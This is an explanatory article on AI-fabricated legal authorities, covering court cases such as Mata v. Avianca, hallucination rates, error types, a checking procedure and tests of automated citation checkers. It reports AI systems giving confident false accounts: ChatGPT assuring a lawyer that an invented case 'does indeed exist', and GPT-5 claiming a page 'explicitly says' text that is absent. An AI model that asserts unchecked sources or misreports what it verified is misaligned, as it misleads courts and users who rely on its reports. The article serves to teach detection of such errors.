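# Teaching people to detect AI-fabricated authorities with real failure cases

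## What fabricated authority is and why it looks real

A fabricated authority is a source, such as a judgment, statute, article or quotation, that someone cites as authoritative although a machine invented all or part of it. The machine is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and false content that it presents as fact is commonly called hallucination. Lawyers, people representing themselves in court and a few judges have relied on invented sources since at least 2023, when a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing six decisions that did not exist.

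In March 2025, after a trial over a claim that lead paint had made two children ill, the Chicago Housing Authority's lawyers filed a motion. On page 25 they relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, 441 Ill. App. 3d 819, 831 (3rd Dist. 2021), in which, they wrote, the Supreme Court "allowed evidence of other sources of environmental contamination". The court's later order, *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), records that the plaintiffs' lawyers replied in May that the case appeared to have been "invented out of thin-air", and that the Authority's lawyers conceded the point in a footnote in June. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, a lawyer at the Authority's law firm had reportedly used ChatGPT without checking its output. The judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed off on the motion to pay $10,000.

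The reference has every part of an American case citation. The party names come first. "Ill. App. 3d" is the third series of the Illinois Appellate Reports, a reporter, or numbered set of volumes that collects a court's decisions. The decision should begin on page 819 of volume 441, and the cited point should be on page 831, the pincite. The brackets give the court, here the Third District of the state's appellate court, and the year. However, the motion attributes the decision to the Supreme Court, while the citation places it in an appellate court. A reader who knows the reporters might have caught that, though tired lawyers make the same mistake with real cases.

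Courts put so much weight on these strings because of precedent. In common-law countries a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it and persuades others, so a lawyer who cites the ruling need not argue the point again. Until somebody opens the volume, the judge trusts that the decision exists and holds what the brief says it does. For a long time that trust was reasonable, because a person who could supply the volume, page, district and year had almost always looked at the decision or at another document by someone who had. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that invented citations appeared in filings before language models, but rarely. They add that when a filer skips the checking, the work passes to the opposing lawyers, the law clerks and the judge, who can spend a long time searching for a case that does not exist.

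### How a language model produces a citation

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a motion arguing that a jury should have heard about other sources of contamination. In the briefs the model trained on, sentences making that kind of argument usually lead to a case name, so the model is likely to produce two surnames with "v." between them. Because the motion is for an Illinois court, an Illinois reporter is likely to follow. After "Ill. App." the token "3d" is very common, then a page number of up to four digits, then a bracket with a district and a fairly recent year. Each step is probable given the steps before it, and the model doesn't check any of them against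 a list of decisions. The format comes out right because it is the most regular part of the training text, but this process only indirectly affects whether the cited decision exists.

Models tend to cite famous cases correctly because lawyers have written citations like "*Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)" so many times that the most likely continuation is also the true one. For an obscure case, Magesh, Surani and colleagues explain in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the training text may hold little or nothing, and the model can produce a realistic year that may or may not be correct. Test results fit this account. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asked models to recover the right citation without any database, using some 24,000 items drawn from 1,000 real American opinions, and the strongest model scored below 7 out of 100. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning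 on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4o and o3, a law graduate found that 66.9% of the precedents the models mentioned were false, against 14.8% of the statutes. A country has far fewer statutes than judgments, and its lawyers quote the same articles over and over.

Models often answer when they have nothing reliable to offer, partly because of how they are graded. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes abstains, and training pushes models toward the higher score. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often models choose a wrong answer about court rulings when they should abstain. It took 5,314 passages in which an American court describes the holding, or ruling, of an earlier case, blanked out the description, and offered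 several candidates plus "none of the listed holdings". In 1,670 passages, the right holding was missing from the candidates, so "none" was the correct answer. Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. The older GPT-4o-mini had the highest error rate, but even Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model with the lowest, was wrong 38% of the time. These were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so we can infer little from these results about the best systems. The most cautious model in the test, a different type that returns probabilities instead of text, made the opposite mistake, wrongly answering "none" for 26% of the passages that did have a right answer.

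### What retrieval changes and what it leaves

Many systems now search a database or the web before answering and put the documents they find into the prompt, so the model continues from the text of actual decisions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh and colleagues compare it to working in an open-book rather than a closed-book setting. The model is much less likely to invent a case name when a real one is already in the prompt.

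Other errors remain, partly because often no single document answers a legal question. Most search systems rank documents by similarity of wording, but the force of a decision depends on which court gave it and when. A passage with the right words may therefore come from the wrong state or state a rule that a later court has replaced. The model's summary can also depart from the documents it was given. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion.

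Users can also be mistaken about whether a tool searches at all. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and ran its own citation check. The platform did neither, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

In an English case from October 2026, the user may not have thought she was using an AI tool. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, relied three times on a case called *R v J* in her record of the decision to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives the reference as [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which follows the English form of year, court and running number instead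 of volume and page. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reports the High Court's finding that "this decision does not exist". The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision of 2009. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer during an internet search. The claimant's barrister accepted that several of the principles the prosecutor had drawn from *R v J* were uncontroversial. An invented source can therefore be cited for correct law, and a reader who already agrees with the proposition has little reason to look the source up.

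### The types of fabrication

How a reader can find the error depends on its type. *Mack v. Anderson* is a non-existent source, meaning that no court decided any such case.

Sometimes a real citation number is given a false case name. Liu and colleagues, who built their classification from actual court filings, give the example of a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975, as a Pennsylvania appellate decision of 27 March 2019. In Westlaw, that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision from a federal court in New York dated one day later. Anyone who checks only that the number brings up a case, without reading its name, will accept the false citation.

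An invented quotation attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves". The case does concern the inherent powers of courts, but the quoted sentence is not in it. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it did not decide. A defence lawyer in another Pennsylvania case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that a plaintiff in a defamation case must show the precise content of the statements and where they came from. The opinion contains nothing on identifying the defamatory words. Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than outright invention, because the link works and a reader can find the problem only by reading the decision. They are also common, with Demir counting 933 of them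 among the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker.

Overruled authority is real, and the writer may describe it accurately, but a later court has taken away its force. Lexis+ AI gave Magesh and colleagues the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Its linked source was a different case that was still good law and described *Casey*. Citing an overruled precedent is not strictly fabrication, and lawyers did it long before chatbots, but it belongs with the other types because the same tools produce it in the same confident form. Liu and colleagues leave it out of their classification and list wrong page references instead. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on automated checking, includes repealed provisions among its four forms of legal hallucination.

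One document often contains several types of bad citation. In *In re Perkins*, an Oregon bankruptcy case summarised by internetcases, a debtor's filing cited one decision that a court had vacated, or cancelled, one that came nowhere near supporting the stated point, and one that did not exist. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* describes another bankruptcy brief. Neither the quoted words nor the issue appeared in the opinion of one case it cited, and the brief placed a Missouri decision in Wisconsin. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) observes that courts readily recognise fake cases and quotations but have more trouble with misstatements of real cases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, may explain why. It notes that a database lookup exposes a missing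 case or a mismatched name, while a false quotation or a misused holding can be found only by checking the text of the opinion.

### How often it happens

Published rates run from almost nothing to two thirds, and much of that spread comes from what the testers counted. Lawyers most often quote 17% to 33%, from Magesh and colleagues, who put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the results as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tools date from May 2024, so these figures are out of date. They also cover more than invented cases, though *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* repeats them as the share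 of responses with "false citations", which is narrower than what Magesh and colleagues measured. LLRX also describes a trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Those with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, made about as many errors of this kind as students who had no AI.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton used a narrower test, counting a citation as a failure only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the citation number. Their rates are therefore a lower bound on error. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, each the free default at the time, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and the free archive CourtListener. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed. The failure rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57%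 for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less well-known ones, which take longer to verify.

Even when each citation is unlikely to fail, a document with many citations can be likely to contain a failure. If each citation fails independently with probability *p*, a document with *n* citations contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For fifteen citations, that is about 17% at the mid-2024 rate and about 64% at GPT-5.1's rate. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster.

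The measurements from late 2026 look better for the strongest models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Even without a search tool, the best models almost never invented a section, while the cheap GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of those it cited. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no sections, but small open models that rarely or never used the tool still invented as many as 24%. Outside law, Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague retested 50 well-known weaknesses of language models on twenty models released up to late 2026. According to Gubailovsky's Russian news report on the work, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), the newest models hardly ever cite papers that do not exist.

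Neither test repeats the Princeton prompts, and the Japanese figures suggest that statutes are easier than case law. Still, wholly invented cases are most likely becoming rare in the output of the best systems while remaining common in that of weaker ones, which many people use without knowing the difference. There is no comparable evidence that misrepresented authority is declining, and readers who seldom see an outright fake may well stop checking.

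That setting makes training difficult, and it raises the question of whether studying real fabrications, with explanations, can teach people to catch new ones. Case teaching, the standard method in American law schools, has students study past decisions in detail so that they can handle new ones. Inoculation, an idea from the psychology of persuasion, warns people about a kind of deception and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real thing. Either method might work here, but it might also teach people only what fakes looked like in 2023, or make them suspicious of genuine authorities too. A course that only made people more suspicious would still lead them to catch more fakes.

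## How to check an authority, and what cannot be seen on the page

Checking an authority takes three skills, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. The first is noticing that the authority needs checking. The second is the existence check, which involves looking up the citation to establish whether the source is real. The third is the support check, which involves reading the source to establish whether it contains the quoted words and backs the claim.

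The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* failed at all three. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, had read it for style without opening any of the authorities. LoDuca testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. His colleague Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief with ChatGPT, ran an existence check on one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He dismissed the result, supposing that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. The airline's lawyers also reported that the few authorities they could find did not support the points the brief cited them for, which a support check would have shown.

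### What a reader can see

The look of a citation is weak evidence that it is real, because language models get the format right most easily. One test is whether the volume number fits the year. Reporters come out in order, so volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series can hold only decisions from around 2019. Castel traced nine invented federal citations in *Mata* to the real decisions printed at those places. He gives the year of eight of those decisions, and all eight match the year on the fake. In four of the eight, the court is right as well. A match is therefore almost no evidence that a case is real, but a mismatch is still worth acting on, as with the Illinois appellate citation that the Chicago lawyers attributed to the Supreme Court.

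Better signs turned up in the text of the fake opinions, which the lawyers handed over only after the judge ordered them to produce copies:

- A judge sat on the wrong court. *Varghese* listed Patrick Higginbotham on a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-east. He belongs to the Fifth Circuit, which pointed this out in a later sanctions opinion of its own.
- The story changed partway through. *Varghese* began as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and became Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight.
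- Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent and confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington.
- The inner citations failed too. Six of the decisions cited in *Varghese* did not exist as cited, and the pages given for them belonged to other cases.

The last of these is the most useful, because anyone can test it without knowing the law. But an inner citation that checks out does not show that the opinion citing it is genuine. *Varghese* also cited real decisions by their correct names and numbers, for statements they do not contain.

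It also helps to know whether anyone else has cited the case. Later courts usually cite an important appellate decision, so a supposedly leading case that appears nowhere else deserves suspicion, though a minor trial-court ruling may go uncited for decades. A fake case can also be cited elsewhere. LoDuca told the court that he could not locate *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a case "cited by the Court in Varghese". Both cases were fake. A quick search for *Varghese* now brings up genuine court documents, because Castel's order and the Fifth Circuit's opinion mention it by name.

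Most of these signs appear in the opinion itself, but a person reading a brief sees only one line of it. Careless-looking citations don't reliably indicate fabrication, because people make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues ran an automated checker over federal appellate briefs from before 2022 and found 17 human errors, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* and a quotation reading "so theoretical and broad" where the opinion has "so abstract and sweeping". If anything, a clean citation that nobody can find is more worrying than a messy one. Law librarians writing in Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations* say they can usually work out which real case a garbled citation refers to, while an invented citation looks legitimate at first but can't be traced to any case.

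### The procedure

The first step is to search a case-law database for the citation alone, without the party names. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* advise searching for the number and the name separately, because a false pairing shows up only when the two lead to different places. This step catches non-existent sources and real numbers with the wrong name attached, if the reader checks the name that comes up. It misses invented quotations, misrepresented authorities and overruled ones. It also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from real briefs in the free archive CourtListener, and about a tenth had no match. Most of those were numbers that only the two big commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, assign.

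The next step is to search by party name, which can find a real case with a mistyped number. A fake that borrows a real name can also pass this search, so the reader has to compare the court and the year. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, on damages for a relative's death. The fake was cited as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision on bankruptcy.

If both searches fail, the reader should try a second database, the printed reporter or the clerk of the court before concluding that the case is invented. These checks can cost money. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a reader without a Westlaw subscription cannot tell which Westlaw-only citations in an opponent's filing are real. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 a query. Canada has a single free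 database, CanLII, so an Ontario tribunal could describe checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII".

Asking a chatbot whether an authority exists is not a substitute for opening the source. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. McLaren and Rowe (2025), in *You're right to be skeptical!*, gave several AI tools a non-existent citation. Some flagged it as fictitious, but others wrote convincing summaries of it, occasionally citing real cases or legislation. A tool that searches the web can help find a source, but the reader still has to open it.

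The third step is to open the source. The reader compares its name, court, date and docket number (the court's own file number) with the citation, and skims the summary to check the subject. This catches mismatches the searches missed and cases on a different subject. It won't catch a real case on the right subject whose holding differs from the one claimed.

The fourth step is to find the quotation. Searching for a short, distinctive phrase works best, because brackets, omissions and line breaks can prevent an exact match on a full sentence. If several different searches fail to find the words, the quotation is probably false. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing. The filing gave the correct volume and page for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision on access to archived e-mails, but the words it quoted, "The duty to supervise is nondelegable",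 are not in the opinion, although the *Zubulake* decisions do discuss similar ideas. The search also catches a wrong page reference, but it doesn't reveal that a sentence comes from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject.

The fifth step is to read the passage around the quotation or, if there is no quotation, the part of the opinion that the citation relies on. The reader has to check whose view the passage states, what conditions the court attaches, and who won. This is the only step that reliably catches misrepresented authority, and it calls for judgement. *Varghese* cited *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch* on the stay, or automatic halt to lawsuits, that follows a bankruptcy filing. *Kaiser Steel* does concern a stay, but one that lets a state court decide a question first. A reader skimming for the word "stay" would have missed the difference. Experienced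 people do not always agree at this step. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge a small set of citations, some of which he had deliberately corrupted, and they matched his labels 84% to 88% of the time.

The last step is to confirm with a citator that the case is still good law. Only this step catches overruled authority. A citator lists later decisions that cite a case and marks those that overrule or criticise it. Free archives such as CourtListener don't have this information, so people without a subscription may need a law library. The Texas library, for example, offers Westlaw and Lexis on site.

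Courts have begun to write parts of this into their rules. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". A few minutes of searching can establish that an authority exists, but checking that it is accurately cited can take far longer.

### Ten citations, step by step

Suppose a brief contains the ten citations below. The brief is invented, but nearly all the errors are documented. Three come from *Mata*. The mistyped *Vela* is one of the human errors that Liu and colleagues found, and Verma changed the page reference in the *Trump Casino* citation to test automated checkers. The checking times, in minutes, are rough guesses for a lawyer with a commercial subscription.

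| Citation | What is wrong | Step that reveals it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | No such case; the page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar* | Citation search | 6 |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | No such case; the number belongs to *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, same court and year | Citation search, if the reader looks at the name | 6 |
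| *Vela v. City of Houston*, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001) | Mistyped; should be 276 F.3d 659 | Name search | 12 |
| *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442 (D.S.C. 2006) | Nothing, but CourtListener does not find the number | Name search on the web | 18 |
| *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003) | Invented quotation | Finding the quotation | 13 |
| *In re Donald J. Trump Casino*, 7 F.3d 357, 371 (3d Cir. 1993) | Wrong page; should be 364 | Finding the quotation | 12 |
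| *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch*, 391 U.S. 593 (1968), on the bankruptcy stay | Misrepresented | Reading the passage | 10 |
| *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992), as current law | Overruled in 2022 | Citator | 10 |
| *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950), on notice | Nothing | None | 10 |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), on damages | Nothing | None | 10 |

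The checks take 107 minutes in total. The two searches take about 30 of those minutes and expose *Varghese* and *Petersen* as fabricated. A reader who stopped there would miss the false quotation, the wrong page, the misused holding and the overruled case. A reader who treated the first empty result as proof would also wrongly accuse the other side of inventing *Vela* and *Walters*, which are both real. Reading the eight passages takes 40 minutes, more than any other step, so a tired lawyer is most likely to skip it, even though detecting misrepresented authority depends on it.

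The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. At this pace, checking them all could take weeks, even allowing for repeats of the same case.

### What automated checkers catch

To measure how much of this work can be done by software, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and put errors into half of those. The other 300 contain language models' statements of what a case held, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw. They then scored five models on 390 of the excerpts, allowing each model up to 30 steps per excerpt to search legal databases and the web, open opinions and take notes.

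Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower figure, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

GPT-5, the best of the five, reached 84.4% recall and an F1 of 55.0%, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its precision was 40.8%, so about six flags in ten were false alarms. Claude Code, a commercial agent that Liu and colleagues ran with the model Opus 4.8, had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%), for an F1 of 68.8%. Which is better depends on who is using it. False alarms are tolerable for a filer checking their own brief, since each takes a few minutes to rule out, but not for a clerk who might accuse someone of misconduct because of a flag.

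False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where bad citations are presumably rarer than in the full collection, in which about a quarter were bad. Suppose a checker catches 84% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 25 of 100 citations are bad, it flags about 21 bad ones and 7 or 8 good ones. If only two are bad, it flags fewer than two bad ones on average and about ten good ones. With the same error rates, about six in seven of its flags are now wrong, and its user may well stop reading them.

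The results by type of error follow the order of the procedure. GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation and every mismatched name, 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page references. Claude Code caught only 3.6% of the wrong page references. The perfect score on non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues built those citations from reporters that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", while the fakes in *Mata* used real reporters. Scores on page references were low partly because a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

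Gaps in a database can mislead a machine just as they can a person. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. When GPT-5 looked up *Walters v. Benedict College* and got nothing, it did what a careful person would do and searched the web, where it found a federal court document quoting the case.

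Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, removed the search problem by giving models the full opinion. They had a language model write 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, some accurate, some contradicted by the opinion and some absent from it. The best of seven models classified 97% of the claims correctly. Across all the models, 15.4% of the claims for which the opinion had no evidence passed as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted claims. Accuracy was lowest, at 72% on average, when a claim introduced a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions.

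Demir and Canbaz also read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. Models often approved a claim that was true in general but not stated in the opinion. One claim described an appeal as concerning someone who left the scene of an injury accident. The opinion gives only a section number of the traffic law, and the models apparently filled in the rest from background knowledge. Human readers are prone to the same mistake, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *R v J* showed.

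Verma's test is the hardest of the three, even though the model sees only the relevant page. He took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the changed cases, but only 37% to 61% of the changed page numbers in citations from court opinions and 52% to 83% in those from briefs. The strongest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, missed 40% of the changed page numbers in citations from court opinions. Missing page numbers cannot explain these results, so part of the problem must be how the models read.

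In the *Trump Casino* example, the brief quotes the court as saying that statements must be "analyzed in context". Verma replaced the correct page with page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted that page and wrote that it "explicitly says" something to that effect. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma analysed, the model's explanation relied on text that was not on the page. Anyone using such a tool should therefore find the words on the page themselves before relying on its explanation.

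Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic. They caught more of the wrong pages (10 to 28 percentage points more on court opinions), but they also flagged more good citations. He concludes that the instructions made them more sceptical overall and no more selective. That is broadly right, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better than his summary suggests. On court opinions, it caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. However, it started with the lowest catch rate and still missed nearly half of the wrong pages. All the models in these tests are older than the best systems of late 2026, which may well do better.

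### Whether a checker weakens the reader

A person who relies on software to find bad citations may get worse at finding them without it. The closest evidence is about judging news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new pairs without help.

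The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21 points on average while they were using it. When they judged new items alone straight afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the drop came from accepting more fakes, while their accuracy on real news held steady.

Rani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot undermined long-term independent judgement, but their data can't support that. The study had no comparison group doing the same tasks without the chatbot, so tiredness, boredom or a harder batch of images could account for some of the fall. A better measure of long-term skill is how people did at the start of each session, before any help. That score fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The study does suggest that people are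 less careful right after working with a tool they trust. They had good reason to trust this one, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong before the study began.

People can't learn to spot fake cases by eye, as they try to do with fake photographs in the news, because the page shows so little. Searching a database does not become harder with disuse. The skills people could lose are noticing that something needs checking and having the patience to read the passage, which are also the skills that the software replaces least well.

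In the MIT study, participants always gave their own verdict before they heard the chatbot's, and their unaided accuracy still fell, so having students decide before they run a checker may not be enough protection. Some participants also misjudged their progress. Eighteen of the 67 began the study sceptical of the chatbot and ended it more confident in it, and several of them said it had taught them to tell true from false, even though the group's results after using it were getting worse. A course that lets people practise with a checker therefore needs to test them some time later, without it, on citations they have not seen.

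## Choosing real fabrications for a teaching collection

Teachers can find practice material for these checks in collections of real errors kept by several people and companies. The largest public collection is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a free online database of court decisions from dozens of countries. Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on the problem, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

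To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". Each row gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the outcome and any money penalty, often with a summary and a link to the decision. The most useful column for a teacher sorts the errors into fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented and outdated material and counts each type. Anyone can download the table as a spreadsheet and filter it.

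The number of decisions grows so quickly that a total means little without a date. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 in late December 2025, and Charlotin's own page showed 1,502 on 29 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, had recorded 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them American. The newest figure is Robert's count of 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

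These are counts of decisions, many of which punish nobody. Vaquill found 587 American entries involving a lawyer, of which 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money. Even if no entry records both, fewer than half record either. The open casebook *Professional Responsibility* already sends law students to the AI Hallucination Cases Database and suggests skimming it for a few minutes to see how often courts sanction lawyers. Students who only skim it will probably overestimate how often this happens, and they will not have checked any citations.

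The Polaris Lab at Princeton, where Liu and colleagues work, keeps another list, with more than 1,000 filings. It merges Charlotin's data with the lab's own, so the two totals are not independent. The lab also publishes its 1,300 test excerpts. Most of the errors in them are planted, but the excerpts are a good source of altered quotations and wrong page numbers, which courts seldom write about.

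The commercial publishers mark these decisions too. Westlaw has added the heading "Use of artificial intelligence", number 46Hk789, to the subject index its editors apply to American case law. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026 the heading held 54 headnotes, which are the editors' summaries of single points of law. Westlaw and Lexis also print a notice above any decision that discusses suspect citations. On 5 June the notices covered 797 decisions on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, compared with Charlotin's 1,058 American cases. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 decisions, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152. Searching by the notice is also unreliable, because the wording can change. The UNC librarian learned that Westlaw had changed it only when a saved search stopped working.

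Collections differ in what they count. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make a judge weep, which is a serious misuse of AI but does not involve a false authority. A teacher who borrows from several lists first has to decide which kinds of cases to include.

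### What the record leaves out

A collection built from judgments contains only errors that somebody noticed. An invented case gets into Charlotin's table only if an opponent or a judge looks it up, the court chooses to write about it, the decision becomes public and a collector finds it. This process must miss many errors, since a lawyer may withdraw a bad citation after a phone call, the parties may settle, or the judge may reject the argument without looking up the cases cited for it.

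In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained fabrications. Most briefs never get a second check, but Charlotin adds that PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations in this one.

Misrepresented authorities are the most undercounted. Charlotin lists 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, and in 47 of them the party had fabricated something outright, usually a case. Sixteen include a misrepresentation, but in all sixteen the party had also invented a source or a quotation. Courts seem to notice a misdescribed case mostly when a fake one has already led them to check the citations. Few entries rest on misrepresentation alone, as the Canadian case *R. v. Chand* does. Demir's count of 933 misrepresentations is therefore probably far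 below the number people file.

Suppose, for example, that people file 100 invented cases and 100 misdescribed real ones, and courts write about 60 of the invented cases and 10 of the misdescribed ones. The record then has six invented cases for every misdescribed one, although people filed equal numbers of each. The ten misdescriptions that courts caught will also tend to be the crudest. Nobody knows the real rates, but a student who learned from such a record would conclude that checking whether a case exists is nearly all they need to do.

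### Whom the record shows

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the American lawyers in the database. She downloaded it on 9 October 2025 and found 117 entries involving lawyers or paralegals. She removed a duplicate and two entries that actually concerned self-represented litigants, then reviewed the court orders in the remaining 114. The lawyers came from 129 firms and public bodies. Half of these were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Only 34 cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

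The sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than 1,000 lawyers, but a class that studied these cases in their natural proportions might still conclude that large firms are safe. The figures don't support that conclusion, because nobody has counted how many briefs each kind of firm files, and many American lawyers work alone or in small firms. Small firms may well be worse at catching fabrications, since they have fewer junior staff to check citations.

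The tool figures could mislead in the same way. ChatGPT has far more users than its rivals, so it would top the list even if it were just as reliable, and in 80 of the 114 cases nobody named a tool. Students who learned to distrust ChatGPT might be less careful with a product made for lawyers, but Pfefferkorn found six cases involving Westlaw's AI tools and three involving Lexis's. In *USA v. Burke*, a lawyer who had used Westlaw's tools and a version of ChatGPT filed a motion with 13 false quotations from case law.

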